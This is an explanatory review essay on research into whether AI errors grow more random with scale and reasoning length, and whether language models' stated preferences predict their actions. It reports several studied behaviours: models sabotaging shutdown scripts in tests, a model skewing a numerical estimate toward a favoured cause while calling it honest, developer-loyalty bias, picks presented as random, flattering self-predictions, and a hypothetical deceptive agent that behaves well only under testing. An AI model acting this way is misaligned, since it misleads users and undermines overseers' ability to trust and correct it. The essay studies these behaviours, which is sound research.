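For a single pass/fail test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so it rises whenever the model improves. The multiple-choice results also have a problem because the researchers' main measure there uses logarithms of probabilities. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) shows that when each attempt is a single letter, this measure treats a model's most common answer as if it were nearly the model's only answer. If that answer is right, the bias almost vanishes and nearly all of the error counts as variance, however rarely the model errs.

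Graham and colleagues ran the original code on invented sets of nine answers to a three-option question. The last column of the table shows the result of using squared error instead.

| Right answers | Wrong answer B | Wrong answer C | Error-incoherence, logarithmic | Error-incoherence, squared error (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.997 | 0.58 |
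| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.940 | 0.50 |

Under either version, a model that is right eight times out of nine scores as more incoherent than one that spreads its answers evenly over all three options, though most people would call the second model more incoherent. Switching to squared error therefore removes the exaggeration but not the underlying problem.

Over a whole test, the logarithmic measure is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual answer to the same question, divided by the number of wrong answers. Suppose a small model answers ten questions 30 times each. It always gives the same wrong answer to five of them, and answers each of the other five correctly 24 times out of 30. It gives 180 wrong answers, 30 of which differ from its usual answer, so its error-incoherence is about 0.17. A larger model always gives the same wrong answer to one question and answers each of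 the other nine correctly 28 times out of 30. It gives 48 wrong answers, 18 of which differ from its usual answer, so its error-incoherence is higher, at about 0.38, even though its answers vary less.

This could explain the rise with size on hard questions. Graham and colleagues reanalysed the original data for Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 with four other measures, including how often two answers to the same question disagree and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in every family. The same was true on GPQA.

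The main results for the other frontier models are less vulnerable to this problem because the researchers asked those models to give a probability for each option instead of answering with a letter. Hägele and colleagues also report similar patterns with squared error.

Better accuracy doesn't always raise the ratio, as the easy questions show. Whether a model's errors look more random as it improves depends on which errors disappear first. If a larger model stops making occasional slips but still gets a few questions wrong every time, perhaps because the answer key is mistaken, its remaining errors are mostly consistent.

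### Why longer attempts disagree more

The link between longer reasoning and more random errors is harder to dismiss. Accuracy falls on questions that take longer, and on a single pass/fail test a lower pass rate means lower error-incoherence. This effect alone would therefore make errors on longer tasks look less random.

Random slips can have the same effect when they accumulate. An agent that is 99% reliable at each step passes a 300-step task only 5% of the time, so its error-incoherence is 0.05 even though every slip was random. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a framework for measuring agents' reliability, also derives that variance rises and then falls as tasks get longer. Scoring only the final result can therefore make random slips look like consistent failure. Hägele and colleagues score each unit test separately on SWE-bench, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

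Differences between easy and hard questions could still produce the trend. Suppose an agent always passes nine of ten short tasks and always fails the tenth. Its failure rate is 10% and its error-incoherence is 0. If it passes each of ten longer tasks 60% of the time, its failure rate is 40% and its error-incoherence is 0.6. Both are higher on the longer tasks, but perhaps only because the agent half-understands those tasks, not because they are longer.

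Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question, splitting them by whether their reasoning was longer or shorter than the median for that question. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence but only slightly different accuracy. The same happened on SWE-bench when they split attempts at each task by the number of actions. Neither differences between questions nor a simple change in accuracy can explain this.

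Failures can become more or less random without changing the overall pass rate, because randomness depends on how the passes are distributed across tests. If the agent always passes one unit test and never passes another, its average pass rate is 50% and its error-incoherence is 0. If it passes each test half the time, the average is still 50%, but the error-incoherence is 0.5.

Even so, length may result from errors rather than cause them. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that most failed attempts go wrong early and then continue at length, with plausible reasoning built on the initial mistake. If several runs start with different mistakes, their answers will differ even though each run is internally consistent. Someone who reads one transcript may see an agent persist with a wrong idea, and would have to compare it with other runs to learn that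 the idea was arbitrary.

Experiments that change the amount of reasoning are a better test of its effect. Hägele and colleagues raised the reasoning budget on GPQA, using the low, medium and high settings of OpenAI's models and limits from about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens for Sonnet 4. Performance improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. These reductions were much smaller than the increase among naturally long attempts, but the experiment gives little reason to think that a larger reasoning budget makes errors more random.

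*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* compares the same models with reasoning on and off, and finds that reasoning makes a model's mistakes more alike. On GPQA, two wrong answers to the same question matched 65% of the time for Qwen3-8B without reasoning and 77% with it. For Qwen3-32B, the share rose from 61% to 74%. This measure ignores right answers, so it can rise even when error-incoherence is high. For example, a model that alternates evenly between the right answer and one wrong answer always makes the same mistake, but its error-incoherence is 0.5.

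Too much reasoning may have a different effect. The same paper cites Ghosal and colleagues (2025), who forced models to keep reasoning past the point where they would normally stop. The models' answers became more varied and less accurate. This is consistent with reasoning helping up to a point, but forcing a model to continue may not resemble an agent choosing to reason for a long time.

Longer reasoning may also increase the random share of error by reducing bias, even if the variance stays the same. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' values distort their answers, found that longer reasoning by Claude Opus 4.7 was associated with less bias on eight of nine estimation questions. The study cautions against concluding that longer reasoning prevented the bias, but raising the models' effort setting did lower bias in two other tasks.

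Longer or denser reasoning can also contain more contradictions within one attempt. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed agents that repeatedly had to choose between waiting and eating. In the quarter of explanations with the fewest words such as "because", "if" and "but", 0.43% supported both choices, compared with 1.54% in the next quarter. This is weak evidence of confusion, because an agent that carefully weighs two options will use more of these words and say something in favour of each.

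Hägele and colleagues drew 320 answers per question from o4-mini on GPQA and averaged the stated probabilities in groups of up to 32. Averaging reduced variance as theory predicts. If variance made up half of the error in a single answer, it would make up about 3% of the error in an average of 32. They note that averaging is often impractical for agents, whose actions may be irreversible.

### Do these errors say anything about goals?

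Hägele and colleagues illustrate their forecast of industrial accidents with an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. This forecast extrapolates far beyond chemistry questions and software repairs.

A model that always gives the same wrong answer about a molecule probably has a misconception, not a harmful goal. *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case* distinguishes bias caused by a lack of ability from bias caused by a tendency to aim for the wrong thing. The small networks in the optimiser experiment missed the lowest point because they were poor imitators, not because they preferred another point. One of the Hot Mess authors replied that he found the distinction unclear, because a lack of ability can itself cause a tendency to behave a certain way. It can, but the two kinds of bias should change differently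 as models improve. More capable models should make fewer mistakes about chemistry, while a model with a harmful goal could become better at achieving it.

The critics also object that the ratio ignores the amount of error. In the post's example, a model has a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, so its error-incoherence is close to 1 although it almost never fails. The author replied that this would still be much better than the reverse, because any unwanted goal would differ between copies and over time. An operator needs to know both the error rate and the ratio. Suppose an agent's failure rate falls from 20% to 5% while its error-incoherence rises from 0.4 to 0.6. Squared bias falls from 0.12 to 0.02 and variance from 0.08 to 0.03, so the agent improves on both despite the higher ratio.

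An agent can also vary between runs while pursuing a fixed aim. A commenter points out that the best strategy in many games is to randomise. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who always chooses rock is consistent but easy to beat. The purchasing agent could similarly steer orders to supplier A by exaggerating B's delivery time on one run and losing B's quotation on another. Its methods would look random, so researchers would need to score which supplier gets the order to see that the agent is consistent.

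The study scores outcomes, so it can in principle detect a deceptive agent. One of its authors says that such an agent would count as biased because it would reliably produce an unwanted result. But this works only if the tests include situations where the agent acts on its hidden aim. An agent that behaved well during testing would show only its ordinary mistakes, which could be mostly random.

Another commenter defends the study's relevance. If capable AI systems tended to combine great skill with a wrong goal, we would expect their failures to be consistent, because a skilled agent has little reason to pursue its goal differently each time. Random failures would be evidence against that view. But the commenter thinks the results are extremely weak evidence about much more capable systems, which seems about right.

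The researchers accepted part of the criticism. They said that the term "coherence" had caused confusion, that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise, and that some of their writing overstated the implications for superintelligence. They then revised their online summary to say that the measure covers only the composition of error, not how often a model fails or how consistent its successful attempts are.

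The forecast also leaves out goals that developers train into a model by mistake. Hägele and colleagues argue that their results make research on such goals relatively more important. If a developer rewards the purchasing agent only for money saved, the agent may learn to choose suppliers that never deliver. Better training toward the same reward would make this failure more consistent, and bias could then make up most of the error.

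Researchers can look for persistent inconsistency without knowing the right answer. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether models' probability estimates obey the law of total probability. For example, an agent's estimate of the chance that a delivery will be late should equal the average of its estimates with and without a port strike, weighted by how likely it thinks a strike is. The study uses three wordings for some of its questions. If the gap between the two figures varies around zero across wordings, the agent's estimates are unstable, but if it stays on one side of zero, they are persistently inconsistent. This method too measures beliefs rather than goals.

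### Evidence from newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the error-incoherence experiments on models released in 2026, but Graham and colleagues tested newer models for contradictions. They put 175 short questions, 20 times each, to 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then grouped each model's answers to the same question into incompatible positions.

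A model's answers can vary without the model making an error if the question is ambiguous or the model is indifferent between the options. Models often sabotaged a shutdown script in tests by Schlatter and colleagues (2026), but Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) found that this largely stopped once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the task. As an example of indifference, Graham and colleagues report that when Khan and colleagues added a neutral option to choices between saving lives in different countries, GPT-4o picked it every time. To try to exclude both causes, the researchers used clear questions with high stakes or obvious answers in the new test, such as whether someone should drive after four beers.

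The 16 models rarely contradicted themselves. The effective number of positions they took per question averaged 1.06, where 1 means always taking the same position. Individual models took a single position on 71% to 94% of questions. But the test used short questions without tools, and most of the models that can reason at length had that ability turned off, so the results don't show whether the newest agents become erratic during an hour of work.

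On the same test, models that researchers had deliberately made to misbehave were unexpectedly inconsistent. A version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code held the equivalent of about 2.4 positions per question, and it gave five incompatible identities when asked 20 times who it was. These contradictions may come from this narrow kind of training rather than from misbehaviour itself, so they are not clear support for the hot mess theory. The training also reduced the model's accuracy on school mathematics by 16 percentage points, and mixing ordinary examples into the training data restored consistency in the related models where researchers tried it.

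### Coherent preferences and random failures in one model

These findings appear to conflict with those of Mazeika and colleagues because the two studies measure different things. Preference coherence is whether a model's choices between outcomes fit one ranking, so it can be measured without right answers. Error-incoherence describes how the model's attempts spread around a target, and doesn't measure whether its wrong answers fit together.

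A model can therefore have both high error-incoherence and high preference coherence. The purchasing agent might always rank Danish suppliers above Portuguese ones and Portuguese above Polish ones, yet fail at unpredictable points in a long customs procedure. A small model might score low on both measures if it misread the same customs form on every attempt and its choices between suppliers followed a fixed but arbitrary pattern full of cycles.

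The evidence from the two studies is more similar than their headlines suggest, because both find that repeated answers disagree less often as models scale. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models give the same answer more often when they repeat a forced choice. In the data from *The Hot Mess of AI*, Graham and colleagues found that larger models also change their answers to factual questions less often.

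Random failures don't necessarily hide a consistent preference, either. Suppose the purchasing agent starts 10,000 orders and abandons 30% of them at unpredictable points, whichever supplier it has chosen. If it sends 55% of the orders it completes to supplier A and the others to supplier B, A receives 3,850 and B receives 3,150. A still gets 700 more orders than B, even though most of the agent's failures are random.

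## Do the preferences a model states predict what it does?

If the purchasing agent favours Danish firms on a questionnaire, it might also recommend Danish suppliers to staff who ask for advice, refuse to help with Portuguese ones, or do careless work on orders that go to Portugal. Researchers have tested language models for similar behaviour and found that a model's stated preferences predict its advice very well, and predict some refusals and small discretionary choices. Their effect on the quality of the model's work is tiny, inconsistent or absent.

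### Naming a favourite

In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models follow their fitted utilities when they aren't given two options to choose between. They asked open-ended questions and checked whether the model's answer was the outcome with the highest utility. The largest models named that outcome more than 60% of the time. Random guessing among five outcomes would succeed 20% of the time, so 60% would be a good score on a list of five or more.

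This makes it unlikely that the ranking exists only in the one-letter format. But the model still only has to state a preference, and it gives up nothing by doing so. A person who ranks ten restaurants and then names the top one as her favourite is consistent, but that doesn't show whether she would walk further to eat there. A test of downstream behaviour has to measure the preference in one conversation and give the model a different task in another.

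### Advice about donations

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran such a test at the UK government's AI Security Institute in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* They used five frontier models from two companies, which they don't name, and 72 entities that a person might donate to. To measure preferences, they asked each model which entity in a pair has the most positive impact on the world, covering all 2,556 pairs five times. They turned the answers into Elo ratings, a chess scoring system in which a player gains points by winning more often than expected.

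Each model also ranked 36 of the entities in a single answer. The two rankings had correlations of 0.91 to 0.92. As a control, the models sorted the entities alphabetically. They did this almost perfectly, and the alphabetical order was nearly unrelated to the preference ranking, so the models were not just using a convenient order.

In separate conversations, a simulated user said they had won $1,000 in a lottery and asked which of two entities to donate it to. Ratings from this advice correlated with the preference ratings at 0.94 to 0.98. When the user had $100,000 to divide among 36 entities, the correlations were between 0.80 and 0.91. No prompt told the models to act on their preferences, and they couldn't see their earlier answers, so they weren't repeating themselves to appear consistent.

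However, the two questions are very similar. An honest adviser with no personal attachments would also recommend the entity she thinks does the most good. The $100,000 prompt even includes an instruction to give more to "more useful" entities. The result shows that a model's judgments carry over between conversations and reach users who ask for advice. This matters to the entities that lose donations, but it doesn't show that the model wants any of them to have the money.

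A harder test would have the user ask about a criterion that conflicts with the model's preferences, such as which entity spends the least on administration. If the model still favored the entities it prefers when the published accounts showed that others spent less, its preference would be distorting its advice. A preference for Danish suppliers would do the same if it changed the agent's answer to "which of these is cheaper?"

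### Refusing to choose

The models often refused to recommend either entity. To get enough answers for the main tests, Slama and colleagues either started the model's reply with a statement of compliance or told the model to start that way. They then asked the donation questions without this help, repeating each one up to 100 times until the model made a choice. All five models needed more attempts when the question involved entities they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. The number of attempts rose especially steeply when the model ranked both entities low.

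The models' explanations for refusing questions also varied with how they ranked the entity involved. In three of the models, 96% to 99% of refusals about entities in the top quarter of the rankings described the choice as a personal one. For entities in the bottom quarter, only 51% to 61% did, and 27% to 30% included a claim that the model had to stay neutral.

One model reached the limit of 100 attempts on 37% of questions. To check whether such cases produced the positive correlations, the researchers excluded that model and dropped the unanswered questions for the other four. The correlations remained positive.

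Controversy could explain both the rankings and the refusals, and this possibility is harder to rule out. Developers train models to be careful with controversial organisations, and a model may also rate such organisations as less beneficial. It would then refuse more often for the entities it ranks low, even if the ranking had no influence on the refusals. And when a user asks which of two harmful organisations to support, refusing to pick one is reasonable.

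### Working for an entity the model likes

The researchers next looked for differences in how well the models performed on BoolQ, a test in which a model reads a passage and answers a yes-or-no question about it. The user claimed to be in a competition and promised to donate the $1,000 prize to one of the 72 entities if the answer was correct. A correct answer would therefore help the entity, even though the question was unrelated to it.

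On the larger set of 9,427 questions, two models were more accurate when the money would go to entities they preferred, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.64. Two others showed no clear relationship. The fifth, Model D, was slightly less accurate for entities it preferred. Its result fell just short of the study's threshold for significance on this set but met it on a second set of 3,270 questions. Before running the experiment, the researchers decided that an effect in two models would count as weak evidence of a general pattern.

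Model C's correlation of 0.64 measures how regularly its accuracy rises with preference, not how much. Its accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred entities to 89.5% for the most preferred, or about 64 more right answers in 9,427. The correlation can be high despite this small difference because every entity's score is based on the same thousands of questions, which leaves little random error to obscure the pattern. A company using Model C for one afternoon wouldn't notice the difference, but it would be real over millions of answers.

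Refusals on BoolQ were also mixed. The two models from one company never refused. Model C refused more often when a low-ranked entity would benefit, Model D refused more often when a high-ranked one would, and Model E showed no significant pattern. Model C was also more likely to object to cheating in a competition when it ranked the entity low, although the competition was the same for every entity. An operator who read only the stated reason would not learn that the model's preference had influenced it.

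Slama and colleagues then gave the models tools and more complex work. They used 53 tasks from GAIA, a test for general assistants, and 16 of the easier hacking puzzles from Cybench. Each model attempted every task five times for each of its five favourite and five least favourite entities. Neither test showed a significant difference between the two groups for any model.

This is weak evidence of no effect. Each model made 2,650 attempts at GAIA and 800 at Cybench, half of them for favoured entities. If half the attempts succeed and all are independent, chance can easily produce a gap of up to about 4 percentage points on GAIA and 7 on Cybench. Comparing attempts at the same task would narrow these margins, but probably not enough to reveal a gap as small as Model C's on BoolQ. The experiment does make it unlikely that there is a large effect, such as a model sabotaging half its work for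 entities it dislikes.

### Offering a model what it prefers

Zhou and Ackerman chose tasks where quality varies more than it does in answers to yes-or-no questions. They had seven models write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. They selected the outcomes using the utilities they had already fitted to each model's forced choices about lives saved and policies.

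For each comparison, a model wrote two entries for the same task. One entry would earn an outcome from the top third of the model's ranking, and the other an outcome from the bottom third. Three small models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI judged which entry was better, without seeing the outcomes the sponsor had promised. They judged every pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

More than half of the 8,400 pairs ended in ties. In the other 3,865, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage for the preferred outcome. If we count each tie as half a win, even the top of the interval corresponds to a win rate below 52%, so any average effect must be small.

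A result like this could simply mean that the test doesn't work, so the researchers changed other parts of the prompt.

| What differed between the two entries | Win rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred outcome instead of a dispreferred one | 51.2% | No reliable difference |
| A plea for maximum effort | 76.8% | Better work |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" in describing the writer | 61.2% | Better work |
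| A harmful cause instead of no sponsor | 40.5% | Worse work |

The plea for effort improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the tasks left room for improvement and the judges could detect it. The harmful causes lowered quality even after the researchers removed outright refusals, so what the sponsor would fund did affect the models' work.

Zhou and Ackerman also tested whether the utilities were too close together to matter, but pairs with a larger gap didn't reliably produce more wins for the preferred outcome. Entries written for preferred outcomes won only 48.6% of the time against the ordinary entries that the plea for effort had easily beaten, so the models weren't already doing their best work in both versions. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference either.

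Text length followed the same pattern. The plea for effort made essays 17 words longer on average and incident reports 66 words longer. A preferred outcome added 0.3 words to essays and 1.6 to incident reports, both well within what chance could produce.

The choice of task mattered because some tests can't show whether an outcome motivates a model to do better. On several standard exams and coding tests, a forceful appeal for effort didn't raise the models' scores, presumably because they already try to get every answer right. The same may be true of BoolQ, which could explain why Slama and colleagues found such small differences there.

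The 76.8% shows that the models can write better on request, which is all the control requires. Developers train models to follow instructions, and a plea for maximum effort tells the model what the user wants, so the result doesn't show that the models have a motive that preferred outcomes fail to engage.

### Is a sponsor's gift a fair test?

In an online discussion of the experiment, one reader suspected that the models could tell the sponsor was fictional. A person who wants a prize but thinks it is fake has no reason to work harder for it. The researchers replied that the harmful causes appeared in the same kind of prompt and did change the models' work. They added that, in their written reasoning, the models treated the offer as real more often than they expressed suspicion.

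The point about harmful causes is only partly convincing. Developers train models not to assist with weapons even in stories and hypothetical cases, so a model may hold back whether or not it believes the sponsor exists. Models have no such training for rewards. The written reasoning is better evidence, though a model can doubt a scenario without writing that it does.

Another reader suggested a more natural prompt, in which a student needs help to pass a course that leads to a career in saving giant pandas, but noted that this would measure the value of one person's career rather than of a panda. It would also be difficult to put human lives at stake in an essay task without making the story implausible. A third reader asked how people behave in the same situation. The study has no human comparison, so it can't show that models differ from people in this respect. It isn't obvious that a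 professional translator would translate better because a stranger had promised to fund a charity she likes.

The experiment's design also makes it hard for an incentive to affect the model's effort. The model has no information about how good the competing entries are, so it can't determine whether more effort would change the outcome. Every prompt also ends with an instruction to concentrate on the task, which might reduce attention to the sponsor, though this applies to the harmful causes too.

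Another difficulty is that a fitted utility only places an outcome relative to the others on the list. It doesn't show whether the outcome is better or worse than nothing. Qwen3.6 Plus gave "one person from Finland saved" a utility of −1.31, which only means that it ranked the outcome well below the average of a list made up entirely of rescues. In three of the four domains, the less preferred option is still a good outcome. A model that puts ordinary effort into any harmless task would write equally well for both options, and would do worse only for outcomes it regards as bad.

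A low place in the ranking may affect a model's work only when it is low enough for the model to object. There is a hint of this in the policy domain, where the dispreferred outcomes include a total ban on abortion, which the models may actually oppose. Only the tenth of pairs with the largest gaps in utility showed a noticeable advantage for the preferred outcomes, at 57.3%. The researchers attribute this to policies alone, and say it looks like poorer work for disliked policies, not better work for favoured ones. This is one group out of ten, so the result may be chance, but it would fit with the findings on harmful causes and the refusals that Slama and colleagues recorded.

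If so, the purchasing agent would fill in the forms as carefully for Portuguese suppliers as for the Danish ones it prefers, because it objects to neither. It might still do poor work on an order from an arms dealer if it objects to that.

### Where preferences do affect behaviour

*Value Leakage* found much larger effects, in newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers, by testing tasks in which a small decision settles the outcome. In its Donation Bet, the user asks for the most accurate possible estimate of an obscure quantity, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentions a bet. If the estimate is above a threshold, money will go to a good cause, and if it isn't, to a bad one. Other prompts reverse this rule. The researchers set the threshold at the median of the model's own estimates without the bet, so an unbiased model would send the money to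 the good cause half the time.

Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave estimates on the side of the threshold that benefited the good cause about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 did so about 58% of the time. The threshold was the same whether the good cause needed a high or a low estimate, so a pull toward the number in the prompt can't alone explain the results. In one case, the good cause would benefit only if Claude Opus 4.6 estimated fewer than 40 million giraffe spots in total. It started at 54 million, then revised the number of spots per giraffe until the total was 36 million, while writing that it was giving its honest best estimate.

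This shows that an answer's consequences can distort it. But the researchers inferred the models' values from the estimates, so the Donation Bet doesn't test whether a stated ranking would have predicted those estimates. The same is true of their tests for loyalty to a model's developer. For example, Claude Fable 5 was asked for research relevant to a job offer. It cited a paper on how employees can make a dull job more interesting. The paper appeared in 50% of answers when the offer came from Anthropic, its developer, and in 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic.

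Another experiment did measure preferences separately. Models rated 100 leisure activities in Los Angeles from 0 to 100. In new conversations, a group of friends asked them to choose between two of the activities at random. GPT-5.5's rating of an activity had a correlation of 0.82 with how often it picked that activity. The correlation fell to 0.53 when the researchers gave it a clock to use as a source of random numbers, and to 0.14 with a coin-flip tool. The clock helped less because the model often decided which digits would mean which activity only after reading the time.

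Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 didn't show this bias at their highest reasoning setting, but did at lower ones. Where the bias occurred, the models may have been choosing activities by how good they would be for the friends. To check this, the researchers had the models also rate each activity for the user's welfare. The models' own preferences usually predicted the picks better, but the two sets of ratings were so similar that the researchers couldn't rule out the welfare explanation.

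The experiment closest to an agent's work measured persistence. The researchers told models to send a small amount of bitcoin to a named recipient, using a payment tool that always returned an error, and counted how many times each model tried before giving up. The recipients ranged from charities to political campaigns. Each model also rated how much it would like each recipient to receive a $10 donation. Models made more attempts for recipients they rated higher, with correlations of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

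The researchers left out runs in which a model refused the transfer, so the result doesn't just reflect refusals. They call the experiment exploratory, and it used only about 15 recipients. With so few, two unrelated measures would correlate at least as strongly as Gemini's did about 12% of the time, and at least as strongly as Claude's did between 1% and 2% of the time, so only Claude's result is fairly convincing. A model might also give up sooner on a transfer that looks improper, such as one to a political party, without disliking the recipient.

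Claude and Gemini also made more attempts when they could choose who would receive the money than they did for any recipient the researchers assigned. This was true even when the assigned recipient was one they chose when given the choice, so liking for the recipient can't explain the difference. Gemini never gave up in 68% of the runs where it could choose, and had made about 149 attempts by the time the researchers stopped it.

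Differences in an agent's persistence can change what a company buys, even if the agent otherwise treats all suppliers alike. Suppose each supplier's website rejects half of all order attempts, and the agent tries up to four times with Danish suppliers but only twice with Portuguese ones. About 94% of its Danish orders will go through, compared with 75% of its Portuguese ones. In the company's records, the Portuguese websites would just seem unreliable.

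### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments that measured a model's preferences separately from its behaviour give the following picture.

| Behaviour | Study | Does the stated preference predict it? |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on donations | Slama and colleagues | Yes, strongly, in all five models |
| Refusing to give that advice | Slama and colleagues | Yes, in all five models |
| Picks that should be random | *Value Leakage* | Strongly in some models, not at all in others |
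| Persistence with a failing payment | *Value Leakage* | Moderately, on exploratory evidence |
| Accuracy on reading questions | Slama and colleagues | Mixed, and by less than one percentage point |
| Refusing reading questions | Slama and colleagues | Mixed, with one model reversed |
| Success on tasks with tools | Slama and colleagues | No effect found, but small ones would not show |
| Quality of writing | Zhou and Ackerman | No effect found |

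Preferences seem to matter most when the task leaves a decision to the model, such as what to recommend, what to pick when asked for a random choice, or how many failed payments are enough. In these cases, a slight preference is enough to change the result, and acting on it takes no extra work. By contrast, to win a writing competition for a favoured cause, a model would have to improve hundreds of words, and it has no obvious reason to write differently for one cause than for another.

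The tasks also differ in how much control the model has over the outcome. In the Donation Bet, an estimate of 36 million instead of 41 million determines where the money goes, while a slightly better essay may still not win. If a model's choices respond to consequences at all, they should respond more when the consequence is certain.

The studies also differ in the options they compare. The Donation Bet contrasts a good cause with a bad one, and the payment experiment includes charities and political parties. Zhou and Ackerman mostly compared one rescue with another. A model could care a great deal about good and bad while its preferences between countries have no effect on its behaviour. This matters for the safety debate because the fitted rankings that caused the most concern are of nationalities and religions.

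Finally, the experiments used different models. The seven models that wrote essays included no Claude or Gemini models, and those two families showed some of the largest effects in *Value Leakage*. The researchers developed most of the tasks in that paper by trying them on Claude, which may have made Claude's effects look unusually large. So we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the tasks and how much from the models.

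One experiment could separate several of these explanations. Researchers could set up a Donation Bet between two outcomes from a model's fitted ranking, such as saving 60 people in one country or 60 in another. The model would control the outcome completely, and neither option would be bad. If its estimates still shifted toward the country it ranked higher, the fitted utilities would predict a distortion that no user asked for. If the estimates didn't shift, the effects in the original bet probably came from a general aversion to bad causes.

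None of these studies shows that a stated preference causes the behaviour it predicts. Something else, such as how favourably people write about a charity, could raise both the model's rating and its persistence. Slama and colleagues, who deliberately kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, think their results probably reflect associations from training data rather than the pursuit of a goal. *Value Leakage* also looked for deliberate underperformance on tests of dangerous capabilities, but couldn't produce it with current models.

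### Can a model predict its own behaviour?

An operator might skip the rankings and ask the agent how it would behave. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether the answers are informative. They ran nine tests of behaviour such as discrimination, lying under pressure and breaking company policy on nine base models from six developers, and ran three of the models both with and without reasoning. In one test, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, separately for each academic subject. They then asked the model to predict these rates and correlated its predictions with the measured rates.

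When the models had only a description of the situation, the average correlation between their predictions about themselves and their behavior was 0.04, so the predictions were almost worthless. The correlation rose to 0.24 when the models could see the exact questions from the test. It was higher, at 0.28, when they were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves. The average of what other models predicted about themselves had the highest correlation, at 0.35, so a developer could have learned more about how one model would behave by asking the others about themselves.

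Part of this advantage probably comes from averaging, which reduces random error. A fairer test is to compare each model's predictions, without averaging, with its own behaviour and with that of other models. The predictions correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models. That difference is too small to suggest that models have much special knowledge of themselves.

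This wasn't because all models behave alike. On the tests of company policy, nearly all the variation that the researchers could measure reliably was specific to individual models, so there was plenty of distinctive behavior for each model to predict. On the tests with tools, however, the models saw only the opening situation, and anyone would find it hard to predict a long interaction from its first message.

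On the four tests that allowed a comparison, the self-reports of larger models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) weren't significantly more accurate than those of smaller models, though the results are too uncertain to rule out a modest improvement. Training models on records of their own behaviour improved some predictions, but it also changed the behaviour, so the models were partly describing how they used to act.

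The one consistent effect of asking a model about itself was a more flattering answer. For harmful behaviour, the models gave rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. A purchasing agent's assurance that it would never favour a supplier is therefore weak evidence, and a company would do better to ask it how often such agents favour one.

These results concern forecasts, but a preference can influence a model's behaviour even if the model can't forecast the effect. GPT-5.5's ratings of leisure activities predicted which ones it picked, even though it usually presented the picks as random. Asking a model what it likes may therefore predict its behaviour better than asking what it will do.

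Blandfort and Pawar also suggest a control that the preference studies need, which is to compare each model's behaviour with other models' rankings. If models have similar preferences, as Mazeika and colleagues found, another model's ranking of charities may predict a model's advice almost as well as its own ranking does. The main tests by Slama and colleagues use only the model's own ranking, so their high correlations for advice may reflect preferences that AI models share. Shared preferences are a harder explanation for the BoolQ results, because if Models C and D rank the entities similarly, the same preference was associated with better work in one model and slightly worse work in the other.

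Self-reports can predict behaviour in some settings. Psychologists have found that people's broad personality traits predict particular actions poorly, but their stated intentions to perform a specific action predict it better. Experiments with 11 frontier models on four tasks found the same contrast. When the questions and the task were in one conversation, the models' stated intentions matched their behaviour about as well as people's do, but their scores on a standard personality test didn't.

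A match between a model's stated preferences and its behaviour within one conversation is of limited use to an operator, because the model can read its earlier answer and act accordingly. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, stated preferences still matched behaviour that depends little on the immediate prompt, such as implicit biases from training, but not behaviour that the prompt strongly influences, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong. Giving the models a persona made their self-reports more consistent across conversations, but didn't make their behaviour match those reports.

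The purchasing agent's lean toward Danish suppliers could be of either kind. If it comes from training and appears under many instructions, asking a specific question such as "would you choose the Danish supplier if the prices were equal?" may get a useful answer. If it depends on how the company words the order, the agent's answer in a separate interview will be of little use for predicting what it buys.

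## Can preferences be inferred from an agent's actions and carried to new tasks?

A company can infer an agent's preferences from its past orders instead of asking the agent what it prefers. The inferred preferences help with planning only if they also explain what the agent does next on a different task. Recent studies have used this method to describe language models' choices within one task fairly well. These descriptions can fail after a small change to the prompt, though some patterns carry over to new tasks.

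### One action fits many explanations

An agent's actions depend on its beliefs as well as its preferences. If the purchasing agent pays 103 for Danish paper when Portuguese paper costs 100, it may favour Danish suppliers, or it may expect the Portuguese delivery to arrive late. Economists call this an identification problem, because the order fits both explanations.

Suppose, for example, that a model diagnoses patients, and that missing a disease is 5 times as bad as a false alarm. If a patient has the disease with probability p, calling her healthy has an expected loss of 5p, and calling her ill has an expected loss of 1 − p. A model that minimises expected loss should therefore diagnose illness whenever p is above 1 in 6. If the two errors were equally bad, the threshold would be 1 in 2.

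Suppose the model diagnoses illness in a patient whose true risk is 20%. It may have estimated her risk correctly but weighted a missed case more heavily than a false alarm. Or it may have weighted the two errors equally but overestimated her risk at 56%.

Watching the model diagnose thousands of patients wouldn't settle the matter. If r is the cost of a missed disease divided by the cost of a false alarm, the model should diagnose illness when

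r × p / (1 − p) > 1

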